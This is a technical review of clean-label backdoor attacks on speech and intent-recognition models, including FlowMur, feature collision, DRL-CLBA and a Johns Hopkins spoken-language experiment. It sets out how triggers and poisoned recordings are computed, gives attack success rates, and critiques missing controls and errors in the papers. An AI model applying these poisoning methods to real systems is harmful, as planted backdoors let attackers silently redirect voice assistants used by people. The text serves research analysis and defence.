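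The optimized trigger beat the best whistle result by about 40 percentage points on each dataset, but this comparison has two weaknesses. First, Lan and colleagues don't say whether the whistle was also at 30 dB, though it probably wasn't quieter, since listeners noticed it far more easily than the optimized trigger. Second, the optimized trigger is a noise, while a whistle is close to a pure tone, so optimization may not account for the whole gap. Poisoning the same clips with random noise of the same length and volume would isolate the effect of optimization, but the paper has no such test. *Narcissus* includes one for triggers that a camera sees in the real world. In that test, a patch of random noise and a white square both failed, while the optimized patch worked.

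#### Changing one setting at a time

Lan and colleagues varied the target-class poisoning rate from 10% (about 230 clips, or 1% of the training set) to 100%. Attack success rose with the poisoning rate, and they report that it stayed above 80% for the optimized trigger even at low rates. As the rate approached 100%, benign accuracy fell sharply for all three triggers, as Turner and colleagues had seen with images, but it fell least for the optimized trigger. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the trigger's low volume and its random position, which leaves different parts of the word uncovered in different clips, so the model can still learn the whole word.

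Longer triggers worked better. The whistle at random positions beat the optimized trigger at 0.1 seconds on Speech Commands and 0.125 seconds on the Persian set, but the optimized trigger did better at every longer duration tested. Lan and colleagues explain that even a very short whistle is easy to learn, whereas a short computed trigger has to work at more positions. Low volume can't explain the optimized trigger's loss, because the formula for *s* fixes its total energy and so makes shorter triggers louder. A 0.1-second trigger has 10% of the speech's amplitude while it sounds, compared with 4.5% for the default length.

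Lan and colleagues also varied the SNR from 10 to 50 dB. Success declined above 30 dB. At 50 dB, the half-length trigger has about 0.45% of the speech's amplitude while it plays, and success dropped suddenly on the Persian set but not on Speech Commands. They point out that the Persian recordings come from noisy places, so at the same SNR the trigger competes with more background noise. A figure for how faint a trigger can be on one dataset may therefore not hold on another.

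The amount of auxiliary data made little difference. On Speech Commands, the attack succeeded 99.74% of the time with 5 auxiliary words, compared with 30 words in the victim's dataset. On the Persian set, it succeeded 95.83% of the time with 4 auxiliary terms, compared with 14 in the victim's dataset, which was the lowest success rate in this series. Poisoning 70% of one class in 30 also lowers the overall poisoning rate to about 2.3% of the training set.

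But the auxiliary words always came from the same collection as the victim's. In Speech Commands, one participant typically recorded many different words, so the attacker's set and the victim's set contain many of the same voices, microphones and rooms. An attacker who collected "how are you" from another source would have recordings that match the victim's less closely. *Narcissus* uses a harder test, since its surrogate and victim use different image collections. The speech experiments show that the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's other words, but not that the attacker can do without recordings made in the same way.

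Lan and colleagues measured an over-the-air success rate of 82.67% on Speech Commands in a lab room, with the loudspeaker one metre from the microphone, and 63.56% in a restaurant. When six people spoke live, the success rate was over 79% for each, but the trigger was as loud as the speech (55 dB). With the trigger at 45 dB, the success rate fell to 57.96%. In a listening test with 20 volunteers, 68% of judgements on clips with a 30 dB trigger were "clean", compared with 78.4% for untouched clips and under 20% for clips with a whistle. The listening test therefore used the same trigger at a much lower volume than the one that worked on live speakers.

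### Backdoor or adversarial perturbation?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small change that makes an ordinary, unpoisoned model misclassify many different inputs. The attacker computes it by fixing a trained model and adjusting the change until the model misclassifies as many inputs as possible. FlowMur uses the same objective. Its surrogate is trained only on clean recordings, and the objective doesn't reward a sound for being easy to learn from poisoned ones. The resulting trigger may work because the victim's model learns it during training, because the sound would have fooled the model even without poisoning, or both.

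The classifier with two features scored "activate" with a trigger as −1 plus whatever the trigger contributed. That contribution can include a weight learned through poisoning and, if the trigger resembles the target word, a direct push that requires no poisoning. A success rate measured only on poisoned models can't separate the two. Playing the trigger louder at test time makes this problem worse. On an unpoisoned model, a sound with a direct push of 0.4 scores −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 and fails. At three times the amplitude, the magnification used in *Narcissus*, it scores −1 + 1.2 = +0.2 and succeeds.

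Poisoning may also add less than expected, because a recording changes the model in proportion to the remaining error. Suppose the victim's half-trained model gives a clean "stop" recording a 95% probability of being "stop". If a trigger that already resembles "stop" raises this to 99%, the error shrinks from 5% to 1%, and the model learns less from the poisoned clip than from the clean one. By this argument, poisoning contributes most where the surrogate and the victim's model disagree, because the trigger doesn't yet look like "stop" to the victim's model and so leaves an error to correct.

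A simple control is to train the victim's architecture on the same recordings without poison, add the trigger to the test clips at the same volume, and count how many the model assigns to the target class. Lan and colleagues don't report this test, though they could have run it on the unpoisoned versions of all four networks, which they trained to measure ordinary accuracy (93.78% to 98.94%). They could also have included it by starting their series of poisoning rates at 0% instead of 10%.

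Their other results give only indirect evidence. Success increased with the poisoning rate, so the victim's model must have learned something from the poisoned clips. The whistle, which nobody tuned to resemble any word, succeeded more than half the time, so clean-label poisoning at 70% can teach a model a trigger that doesn't itself push the model toward the target word. The computed trigger probably benefited from the poisoning too. Other findings fit both explanations. The trigger worked on architectures other than the surrogate's, but adversarial perturbations often do as well. It also survived the removal of neurons that clean speech rarely activates, as a sound that acts through ordinary speech features would.

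*Narcissus* doesn't make clear whether it includes the missing control, a test of the optimized trigger on unpoisoned models. Its main results have a column headed "Clean", with attack success rates of 0.44% on CIFAR-10, 0.00% on PubFig (celebrity faces) and 0.13% on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). If these come from unpoisoned models tested with the optimized trigger, the trigger alone hardly pushes inputs towards the target class. But the paper doesn't specify which trigger was used, or whether there was one. The clean CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 4.41% of images, which is 0.49% per class if spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, so one would measure about 0.44% with no trigger at all. The same calculation gives 0.18% for Tiny-ImageNet. The 0.44% figure also reappears in a comparison of different triggers, and a test of one defence lists the success rate for a model trained without poison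 as "NA".

The result on PubFig makes the omission more troubling. Poisoning three photographs out of 12,454 was enough for a success rate of 99.89%. At the same poisoning rate, a corner patch with changed labels, normally a much easier attack, never succeeded. Perhaps the victim's model learned a general rule from three pictures. *Narcissus* attributes the success to the similarity between faces and to the larger images, which leave more room for a trigger. Both would also make an unpoisoned model easier to fool. The abstract of the published version of *Narcissus*, from November 2023, describes the trigger's features as just as durable as those of the target class. If so, an unpoisoned model that relies on such features should also respond to the trigger.

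Huynh and colleagues saw the problem directly. When they trained their generator only to reach the target class with a small pattern, it drifted towards adversarial noise that caused misclassification "even without data poisoning", which they regard as defeating the purpose of a backdoor. They describe the method of *Narcissus* as "quite similar to adversarial attack". Their remedy is an additional term in the generator's loss:

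*L*( *h*(*x* with trigger), *y* )

Here *h* is a separate, unpoisoned classifier and *y* is the correct label. The term penalizes any pattern that fools *h*, so the generator must find patterns that only a poisoned model responds to. They argue that one unpoisoned classifier is enough because patterns that fool one network tend to fool similar ones. They report a success rate of 97.73% with this term and 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, which is half of the target class. An optimized trigger can therefore work well even when the attacker penalizes it for acting as an adversarial perturbation, at least for images and with that much poison.

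FlowMur's attacker couldn't simply add the same term. Its surrogate is an unpoisoned classifier, so one part of the loss would fall when the trigger fooled an unpoisoned model and another would rise. Huynh and colleagues avoid this conflict by training their surrogate, but not *h*, on the poison. A speech attacker using their method would also have to poison the surrogate and keep retraining it. This should be possible with FlowMur's limited data, since the attacker already has the target class and other words to train on, but the surrogate would still have to learn the trigger the way the victim's model does.

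A developer choosing a defense needs to know whether the model learned the trigger from poisoned recordings or whether the same sound would also fool a clean model. Removing the poisoned recordings from the dataset protects against a learned trigger, but not against a sound that fools clean models. The distinction also affects the claim that a few poisoned recordings are enough. If the trigger already works half the time without any, the recordings can account only for successes beyond that half.

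Lan and colleagues propose a use for FlowMur that depends on the missing control. The owner of a speech dataset could hide a trigger in it, then play the trigger to a suspect model. If the model responds, the owner would conclude that its developer trained on the dataset without permission. But if the trigger also works on models that were not trained on the dataset, the owner would wrongly accuse their developers.

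## How does altering the poisoned recordings make the trigger easier to learn?

FlowMur leaves the word in the poisoned recordings as clear as before, so the victim's model can still classify them without learning the trigger. Some attackers therefore alter the speech as well. They can make the correct word harder to recognize, so that the model needs another cue. Or they can use feature collision, which alters the recording so that the network represents it much like a different word with the trigger playing.

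### Weakening the word

Turner and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) to make images harder to classify before adding their trigger, and one attack on spoken language understanding does the same to whole utterances. In the two-feature classifier, this lowers *r*, the evidence for the correct word that remains in a poisoned clip.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to speech in a 2025 article, *Clean-label backdoor attack based on robust feature attenuation for speech recognition*. According to Huang and colleagues, the attack uses a surrogate model to weaken the recordings' robust features and then transfers to the target model. Robust features survive small changes to the input; the hiss at the start of "stop" may be one.

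Huang and colleagues call this attack TUAPBA ("Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbation Backdoor Attack") and say that it combines weakening with feature collision. The name suggests that its trigger is a single computed sound that pushes any recording towards the target class. If so, it raises the same question as FlowMur's trigger about how often it would work on an unpoisoned model.

An attacker can also look for recordings in which the word is already weak. According to Huang and colleagues, *CATS*, a 2025 attack by Tang, Xu and Sun, finds vulnerable recordings near the decision boundary, where the model almost prefers another word, and embeds an adaptive trigger in them. In such recordings *r* is low before the attacker changes anything. The full title of *CATS* includes the phrase "via speech synthesis", but Huang and colleagues don't explain whether synthesis supplies the triggers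 or whole recordings with a suitably weak word.

### Feature collision

A network's second-to-last layer turns each recording into a list of numbers, its feature vector. The last layer only draws boundaries between these vectors, so two recordings with the same vector get the same label, however different they sound.

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* uses this to craft an altered example *x*′:

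*x*′ = arg min<sub>*u*</sub> ‖*φ*(*u*) − *φ*(*z*)‖² + *β* ‖*u* − *x*‖²

Here *φ* is the network up to its second-to-last layer, *x* is the original example and *z* is the one to imitate. The first term pulls the feature vector towards that of *z*. The second keeps the result close to *x*, so that a person would still give it the same label, and *β* sets the balance between the two terms. In *Poison Frogs*, *z* is the one test image that the attacker wants misclassified. In a backdoor attack, *z* could be a recording of "activate the lights" with a whistle, and *x* could be a recording of "deactivate the lights".

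Suppose the feature vector has two numbers. The first is the evidence from the words, +1 for "deactivate" and −1 for "activate". The second is 1 if the network detects a whistle and 0 if not. An ordinary "deactivate" clip is at (1, 0), and "activate" with a whistle is at (−1, 1). The attacker alters some "deactivate" clips, without adding a whistle, so that their feature vectors move part of the way from the first point to the second. The last layer then learns a weight *a* for the words and *b* for the whistle. As before, these are the smallest weights that give every clip a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

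| Distance moved | Feature vector of poisoned clip | Weights learned | Score of "activate" plus whistle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (1, 0) | *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | −1, attack fails |
| 25% | (0.5, 0.25) | *a* = 1.6, *b* = 0.8 | −0.8, attack fails |
| 40% | (0.2, 0.4) | *a* = 1, *b* = 2 | +1, attack succeeds |
| 100% | (−1, 1) | *a* = 1, *b* = 2 | +1, attack succeeds |

A complete collision gives the same weights as dirty-label poisoning, because the last layer receives the features of "activate" with a whistle, paired with the label *deactivate*, although nobody has changed a label. If the clip has moved only 25% of the way towards "activate", the classifier can still fit it by relying more on the words, and the attack fails. The attack starts to work once the clip has moved a third of the way.

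Weakening only makes a trigger easier to learn, so the attacker still has to add the trigger to the poisoned clips. After a collision, the clips contain something the network mistakes for a whistle, but someone searching the dataset for whistles would find none.

#### When the network learns to undo the collision

The calculation assumes that the feature vectors stay fixed while the last layer learns. This is true if the developer retrains only the last layer of an existing network. *Poison Frogs* tested this case on photographs of dogs and fish. In all 1,099 trials, a single altered photograph made the model misclassify the chosen test image, and it rotated the boundary between the classes by 23 degrees on average. The attacker's task was easy because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images to fit.

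When the researchers instead retrained every layer of a smaller network, the boundary hardly moved. The early layers changed until they placed the altered image back among the images of its own class, which undid the collision. Reaching a success rate of up to 60% took about 50 altered images, each overlaid with a faint copy of the target image, called a "watermark". *MetaPoison* (2020) gives the watermark's opacity as 30% and reports that the collision method failed without it. The equivalent in speech would be to mix a quiet "activate the lights" into recordings of "deactivate the lights", which a listener might well notice.

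A collision is also specific to the network the attacker used to compute it. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) notes that two examples with similar feature vectors in one network may have very different ones in another. Later attacks on images therefore surround the target's feature vector with those of several altered examples instead of trying to match it with each one. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) arranges them so that the target is at the centre, because a target near the edge of the group can easily end up outside it when the network changes.

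### Triggers that never appear in the training data

Dao, Doan and Wong, in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, distinguish attacks that design a better trigger, such as *Narcissus*, from "hidden-trigger" attacks, in which the trigger appears only at test time. Their own attack, on images, is a hidden-trigger attack. Instead of matching individual examples, one version alters target-class images until their mean feature vector is close to the mean for source-class images with the trigger. They also retrain the attacker's model on the altered images at regular intervals while computing them. This should help with the problem in *Poison Frogs*, since the attacker's network then adapts to the poison much as the victim's will.

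In *CSSBA*, Shen, Hou and Li (2023) combined a collision with triggers that differ between images. According to Huang and colleagues, CSSBA hides a trigger in each image with a steganography network, which conceals one signal inside another, and then uses PGD to move target-class images towards the images with hidden triggers.

*Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) argues that triggers that differ from sample to sample have to be weak to stay hidden, and that networks then can't learn them effectively from correctly labelled data. Networks can learn such triggers when the labels are changed. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDBACK*, passed speech through a fixed filter that delays some frequencies more than others, so the effect on the waveform depended on what the speaker said. After they relabelled the filtered recordings, the attack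 success rate was above 94% for all six combinations of dataset and speaker-recognition network. A collision produces the effect of a changed label while leaving the label as it was.

### How DRL-CLBA makes its recordings

Huang and colleagues brought hidden triggers and feature collision to speech in DRL-CLBA, which they released as a preprint in July 2026. Its main change from CSSBA is to replace PGD with a reinforcement learning program, which tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to choose actions that bring a high total reward.

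Suppose the source word is "go" and the target word is "stop". The attacker first hides a single-frequency tone in recordings of "go". A preparation network compresses the tone, a hiding network merges it with the recording, and a reveal network tries to recover it. The attacker trains them together to minimize

‖*x*<sub>go</sub> − *x*<sub>hidden</sub>‖ + ‖tone − recovered tone‖

The first term keeps the new recording close to the old one, and the second ensures that the new one still contains the tone. This loss does not require the tone to affect a speech classifier. The attacker then runs the recordings through the classifier and stores their feature vectors, which Huang and colleagues call anchors.

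The next stage moves recordings of "stop" towards these anchors. At each step the program receives a state with four parts:

*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = [ *φ*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), *φ*\*, ‖*φ*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *φ*\*‖, ‖*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>‖ ]

These are the feature vector of the "stop" recording as altered so far, the anchor's feature vector *φ*\*, the distance between the two, and the distance of the altered recording from the original *x*<sub>0</sub>. The action is a change Δ*x*<sub>*i*</sub> to the recording itself. The program adds it and then applies the projection familiar from PGD:

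*x*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = Π<sub>*ε*</sub>( *x*<sub>*i*</sub> + Δ*x*<sub>*i*</sub> )

The result therefore stays within *ε* of the original recording, however many steps the program takes. The objective in *Poison Frogs* has no such limit, only the penalty *β*, and *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) says that in practice a penalty doesn't guarantee that the example will still fit its label. Dao and colleagues found that projection often left visible noise in pictures of faces, so they replaced it with a penalty that also smooths the changes. DRL-CLBA uses both a projection and a penalty.

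The penalty is one of three terms in the reward:

reward = − *λ*<sub>1</sub> ‖*φ*(*x*<sub>*i*+1</sub>) − *φ*\*‖ − *λ*<sub>2</sub> ‖*x*<sub>*i*+1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>‖ + *λ*<sub>3</sub> · (1 if the classifier still answers "stop", otherwise 0)

The *λ* values are fixed weights. The *λ*<sub>1</sub> term rewards the collision, the *λ*<sub>2</sub> term penalizes audible changes, and the last term adds a bonus when the classifier recognizes the right word. An older image attack, BlackCard, has a similar term, according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020).

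The bonus seems to conflict with the collision, because if the altered "stop" had exactly the feature vector of "go" with a hidden tone, an unpoisoned classifier would presumably answer "go" for both. In the two-number example, the attacker can satisfy both terms by moving a clip between a third and half of the way to the anchor. The attack begins to work after a third of the way, and an unpoisoned classifier still gives the correct answer until halfway.

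Two networks learn from the rewards. The actor takes a state and outputs a change. The critic estimates the total reward that change will eventually bring, and training moves this estimate towards the reward just received plus a discounted estimate for the next step. Training also shifts the actor towards changes for which the critic gives a high estimate. The program can therefore take a step that earns little reward now if it leads to a better position later, whereas PGD follows the gradient at each point.

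After training, the attacker freezes the actor. For each "stop" recording to be poisoned, the program picks the nearest anchor and applies the actor repeatedly until the recording's feature vector is close enough to the anchor's or the step limit is reached. The victim then trains normally on the altered recordings, which keep their correct labels. Huang and colleagues say that this compels the model to associate the anchors' region with "stop". *Poison Frogs* gives a reason to doubt that the model must learn this association, because a network that retrains all its layers can move the altered recordings out of that region. DRL-CLBA computes its collisions on a fixed feature extractor, without the repeated retraining that Dao and colleagues use.

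### Access to features without gradients

The claim by Huang and colleagues that their attack doesn't need full access to the target model's gradients is correct in a narrow sense. The actor learns from the critic's gradients, and both networks belong to the attacker, so no calculation has to run backwards through the classifier. (One passage does say that the program interacts with its environment to "obtain gradient information", which is hard to square with the rest.)

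But every state contains *φ*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), the feature vector from the classifier's second-to-last layer, so the attacker has to run each altered recording through the classifier and read that layer, up to 100 times per recording in one of the experiments. Huang and colleagues suggest that the method might work where "only model outputs are accessible". They are counting the feature vector as an output, but a voice assistant returns only a word or an action, perhaps with a confidence score.

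Since the victim's final model doesn't exist yet, the attacker has to use an earlier version or a surrogate. Huang and colleagues tested surrogates that differed from the victim's model, with somewhat lower success. But an attacker who has trained a surrogate can read its weights, compute its gradients and run PGD. Reinforcement learning can be used where PGD can't only if the attacker can see a model's feature vectors but not its weights, as might happen if a company sold speech features as a service. Otherwise, reinforcement learning is worth using only if it produces better poisoned recordings than PGD does.

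### Does reinforcement learning make better poison?

Huang and colleagues compared DRL-CLBA with five other attacks on four networks. They adapted two of these, Ultra and OneSpec, from dirty-label attacks, using PGD to produce the collisions. Ultra uses an ultrasonic trigger, and OneSpec uses the single-frequency tone that DRL-CLBA hides. The other three are CBA (the attack by Turner and colleagues), CSSBA and TUAPBA. The poisoning rate was 0.8%, but it is unclear from the preprint whether that is a share of the whole training set or of the target class.

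The keyword experiments used Speech Commands with 35 words, AudioMNIST with ten and LibriKWS-20 with twenty. These are the average attack success rates over the four networks, recalculated from the individual results:

| Attack | Change to the poisoned recordings | Speech Commands | AudioMNIST | LibriKWS-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | Collision by PGD | 33.9% | 45.2% | 24.8% |
| OneSpec | Collision by PGD | 43.7% | 51.7% | 41.0% |
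| CBA | Weakening | 54.6% | 65.0% | 51.0% |
| CSSBA | Collision by PGD, hidden trigger | 72.0% | 80.0% | 61.8% |
| TUAPBA | Weakening and collision | 78.2% | 83.7% | 78.9% |
| DRL-CLBA | Collision by reinforcement learning, hidden trigger | 88.1% | 90.1% | 87.7% |

DRL-CLBA also had the highest success rate in all 28 combinations of dataset and network, including those for speaker and emotion recognition. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 2.65 to 20.94 percentage points. In the keyword experiments, the poisoned model's benign accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of the unpoisoned model's. The poisoned model was more accurate in nine of the twelve cases, which suggests that differences of about a point are chance variation between training runs.

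The table suggests that hiding the trigger improved the attack more than replacing PGD with reinforcement learning did. On Speech Commands, the result rises from 43.7% to 72.0% with CSSBA, which hides the trigger but keeps PGD, and to 88.1% with DRL-CLBA, which uses reinforcement learning. OneSpec and DRL-CLBA start from the same tone, but the preprint doesn't establish that the settings were otherwise equal, so this is only a rough guess.

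The Ultra baseline may be weak simply because Speech Commands recordings are sampled 16,000 times per second and can't represent sound above 8,000 hertz, which is well below the ultrasonic range. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the trigger.

#### The number of steps

PGD and the trained actor both alter a recording step by step, so Huang and colleagues also compared them after equal numbers of steps. They used Speech Commands and ERes2Net, a convolutional network. Some of the results were:

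| Steps | CSSBA | TUAPBA | DRL-CLBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97% | 1.05% | 0.89% |
| 10 | 2.74% | 3.85% | 2.47% |
| 40 | 38.48% | 56.47% | 46.78% |
| 60 | 60.78% | 63.78% | 62.78% |
| 80 | 68.72% | 67.18% | 72.84% |
| 100 | 78.15% | 76.12% | 83.45% |

The preprint describes these figures incorrectly in several places. It says that DRL-CLBA's 46.78% at 40 steps nearly matches or exceeds its rivals' results at 100 steps, but those were 78.15% and 76.12%. It also says that DRL-CLBA overtakes the others at 10 steps, where it is last, and leads substantially from 60 steps, where TUAPBA is still ahead.

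DRL-CLBA leads at 80 and 100 steps, but all three attacks gained about 10 points over the last 20 steps, so none had levelled off and PGD might catch up with more steps. In the main comparison, TUAPBA reached 85.22% on the same dataset and network, more than DRL-CLBA reached here in 100 steps. The attacks also differ in effort at equal step counts, because Huang and colleagues ran the collision training for 3,000 epochs.

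The row for a single step may be the most useful. After one step the recordings have hardly changed, and the triggers succeed about 1% of the time. If the test clips carried the triggers at full strength, this is close to the control that Lan and colleagues left out, which would test a trigger on a model without effective poison. It suggests that the altered recordings create the backdoor and that the sounds don't fool the model by themselves. The low figure is surprising for TUAPBA, because a targeted adversarial perturbation should succeed more than 1% of the time even on a clean model. Perhaps the attack builds its trigger during the same steps.

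#### Errors in the preprint

The averages in the text don't always match the tables. For DRL-CLBA, the text gives 88.09% on Speech Commands, 89.76% on AudioMNIST and 90.12% on LibriKWS-20, but the individual results average 88.09%, 90.13% and 87.66%. For each of DRL-CLBA, Ultra and OneSpec, the text's LibriKWS-20 figure is the table's AudioMNIST average, apart from rounding, and its AudioMNIST figure matches none of the three datasets. An earlier draft may have listed a different dataset second.

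The preprint contains errors that look careless rather than intended to inflate the results. The text gives DRL-CLBA's lead over the average rival on LibriKWS-20 as 25 points, but the table gives 36. For speaker recognition on VoxCeleb1-50, the text reports 87.45%, but the table's average is 89.87%, and the text assigns the averages for CBA and TUAPBA to the wrong attacks. The preprint also refers to "test images" and "pixel space", although its experiments are on speech.

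Huang and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so a lead of three points on one network could be chance. They call the changes imperceptible but don't give *ε* or a signal-to-noise ratio, or describe a listening test. The main tables also don't name the target word, which matters because the success rate in a separate test ranged from 78.9% for "no" to 89.6% for "left". That spread is as large as many of the gaps between attacks.

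The paper also doesn't name the words used as sources. The method moves "stop" recordings towards triggered recordings of a source class, so it should work best on that class. According to a later passage, the model assigns triggered inputs to the target class whatever their true label, which would be a much stronger result.

#### Removing parts of the reward

Huang and colleagues retrained the program without the penalty for changing the recording. On Speech Commands, success rose by up to one point on each network, while benign accuracy fell by 2.75 to 4.48 points. They conclude that too much distortion harms the model. The size of the drop is puzzling, though. With 35 words of similar frequency, misclassifying every recording of the target word would lower accuracy by only about 3 points, so a drop of 4.48 points means the model got worse at recognizing other words too. The projection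 should also have limited the distortion even without the penalty.

When Huang and colleagues removed the bonus for keeping the correct answer, the attack's success rate fell by 5 to 13 points on all four networks. The two-number example doesn't predict this drop, because in it, moving a clip further towards the anchor never weakens the attack. They explain that a collision isn't enough if the recording strays too far from the target class. For instance, a network that retrains all its layers might memorize recordings that no longer resemble "stop" as exceptions instead of learning what they share with the anchors, though nobody has tested this. A plot of the features after training shows the poisoned recordings clustered next to the ordinary target-class ones, but Huang and colleagues don't say where triggered recordings of other classes end up, which would show whether the collision survived.

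#### Emotion recognition

DRL-CLBA was less successful when the classes were emotions. Huang and colleagues used recordings of ten Chinese speakers and ten English speakers in five emotional states. The attack success rate averaged 77.4% on the Chinese set and 83.3% on the English set (given as 79.18% in the paper's text). TUAPBA reached 61.4% and 71.4%, and CSSBA 47.2% and 55.4%, so their success rates fell even more than DRL-CLBA's.

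Huang and colleagues suggest that emotional speech is more spread out in feature space. "Angry" recordings contain many different sentences, so their feature vectors may have less in common than those of people all saying "stop". Each altered recording would then influence a smaller part of the class. The number of classes could also explain some of the difference. If 0.8% is a share of the whole training set, it equals about 28% of one class when there are 35 words, but only 4% when there are five emotions.

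## Do clean-label attacks work against spoken language understanding?

Clean-label attacks can work against a model that recognizes intents, but nearly all the evidence comes from one experiment at Johns Hopkins University. When the attacker altered 10% of the recordings of the target action, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on average. At 1.5%, the outcome depended heavily on chance.

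### An answer in three parts

A keyword spotter or an emotion recognizer outputs one label per recording, but an intent model outputs a sequence. For "activate the lights", the sequence is *activate, lights, none*. An attacker who wants the lights off has to change the first element without changing the other two. A trigger that changed the output to *deactivate, music, none* would not turn off the lights, because the command would apply to the music instead.

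A sequence model produces the elements one at a time, and each depends on those before it. For a recording *x*, the probability of an answer with action *a*, object *o* and location *l* is

P(*a*, *o*, *l* | *x*) = P(*a* | *x*) · P(*o* | *a*, *x*) · P(*l* | *a*, *o*, *x*)

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this product, so it is the sum of three errors, one per element. Suppose the attacker distorts a recording of "deactivate the lights" so that the model mistakes the verb for "activate", then adds a whistle and keeps the label. The model can still predict *lights* and *none* from the words, so those two errors stay small. Almost all the remaining error is in the action, and the model can reduce it by associating the whistle with *deactivate*. The three-part answer may therefore not make the attack much harder, as long as the distortion affects only the action.

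Transcription is a harder target. A transcript can run to more than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the attacker in *GhostWord* has to relabel a whole sequence. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) tested dirty-label attacks on models that connect a speech encoder to a language model. One trigger per recording corrupted predictions of the speaker's gender, emotion or age, but the attack failed on transcription until the attacker repeated the trigger throughout the recording. Age predictions, like transcripts, weren't limited to a fixed list of answers, so the length of the output probably matters more than whether it comes from such a list.

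In *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024), the attacker trained Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, to transcribe everyday sounds as commands such as "turn left" or "shut down". The attacker added the sound to the start or end of a recording and the command to the same end of its transcript. A clean-label attacker can't do this, because the transcript then contains words that nobody says in the recording.

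An intent model is much closer to a classifier, with only 31 possible answers in Fluent Speech Commands. The Johns Hopkins researchers note that their task isn't "language understanding" in the general sense.

### The Johns Hopkins experiment

In *Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems* (2024), Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues adapted the image attack by Turner and colleagues to spoken language understanding (SLU). They used Fluent Speech Commands, a dataset of 30,043 utterances.

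They attacked a conformer RNN-Transducer. The conformer turns the audio into a series of vectors using convolution and attention, and the attention compares distant parts of the recording. A recurrent neural network (RNN) keeps track of the elements the model has already produced. At each step, the transducer either outputs the next element or outputs a blank and moves forward in the audio. Training adds up the probabilities of every timing that gives the right sequence, so nobody has to mark where in the recording the speaker names the action.

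The conformer had 12 layers but a hidden dimension of only 16, so it represented each moment of sound with 16 numbers. Ordinary speech recognizers use hundreds. Training took only six passes through the data, or about six hours on one graphics card. When trained without poison, the model got 0.27% of the actions, objects and locations wrong, though the error rate was up to 1.5% in other training runs. The poisoned models' error rates were generally in the same range.

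The attacker wanted the model to output *deactivate* when someone gave an "activate" command while a short car horn sounded. Li Xinyuan and colleagues chose the horn because it is a realistic noise and because it is one of the triggers listed in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library to which they added their attack.

This attacker has much more information than FlowMur's. They have the unmodified dataset, including all the other classes, and train a surrogate on it with the victim's architecture and training recipe. The only thing they don't know is the random seed, which determines things like the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

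### One recording from selection to training

An attacker might choose a recording of "deactivate the lights", labeled *deactivate, lights, none*. In the basic attack, the attacker picks it at random from the *deactivate* recordings, while in the ranked version, the attacker picks it because it is hard for the surrogate model to recognize.

The attacker then uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to push the recording towards *activate*. If the total energy of the change exceeds a limit, the projection scales the whole change down to that limit. FlowMur's *ε* instead limits each reading separately.

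In the main comparison, changes to a recording had to stay 30 dB below the speech. For a recording with an average (root mean square) amplitude of 0.05, that allows an average change of 0.0016, or about 3%. But the limit applies to total energy, so the program can concentrate the change in one place. If the recording lasts two seconds and the syllable "de-" takes a tenth of a second, a change confined to that syllable could reach 14% of the recording's average amplitude. This may matter because "deactivate" contains "activate", so masking the first syllable might be enough. However, Li Xinyuan and colleagues don't show where in the recordings the changes fell, and the dataset also includes commands without these verbs, such as "put on the music".

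Next, the attacker adds the car horn at 20 dB, with ten times the power of the PGD change. The horn is a designated trigger, and the attacker optimizes the speech around it, whereas FlowMur optimizes the trigger itself.

The label stays *deactivate, lights, none*. If the PGD change causes errors in the victim's network as well as the surrogate, the horn is the easiest feature for the victim's network to use to predict the label.

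To test the backdoor, Li Xinyuan and colleagues added the horn to "activate" commands and counted how often the model predicted the action *deactivate*. This measure doesn't include the object or location, so *deactivate, music, none* would count as a success for "activate the lights". It also covers only one source class, unlike the success rates for keyword attacks that redirect all non-target words.

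### Clean labels against changed ones

Li Xinyuan and colleagues compared the attack with an ordinary dirty-label one using the same horn at the same volume. The percentages in the table are shares of the *activate* recordings for the dirty-label attack and of the *deactivate* recordings for the clean-label attacks.

| Share poisoned | Dirty-label | Clean-label, random choice | Clean-label, hardest recordings | Clean-label, easiest recordings |
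|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.7% | 1.8% | – | – |
| 2% | 99.5% | 0.8% | – | – |
| 5% | 94.7% | 21.0% | 79.5% | 35.1% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 15.5% |
| 20% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 99.7% | 93.2% |
| 50% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |

Li Xinyuan and colleagues also report the control that is missing for FlowMur. A model trained without poisoning answered *deactivate* to only 1.3% of the "activate" commands with the horn, so the high success rates must come from the poisoned recordings rather than the horn alone. Compared with this baseline, the random clean-label attack had no measurable effect at 1% or 2% poisoning, where the dirty-label attack succeeded most of the time. At 10%, the two attacks were nearly equal.

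The comparison doesn't show how much PGD contributed. Turner and colleagues tested their image trigger with and without distorted images, but Li Xinyuan and colleagues don't report adding the horn to otherwise unaltered "deactivate" recordings. Such a run at 10% would show whether the distortion was necessary.

### Why hard recordings make better poison

To rank the recordings, the attacker runs each one through the surrogate and calculates the loss for its correct label. The loss is 0.001 if the surrogate gives that label a probability of 99.9%, and 0.51 if it gives 60%. The attacker poisons the recordings with the highest loss.

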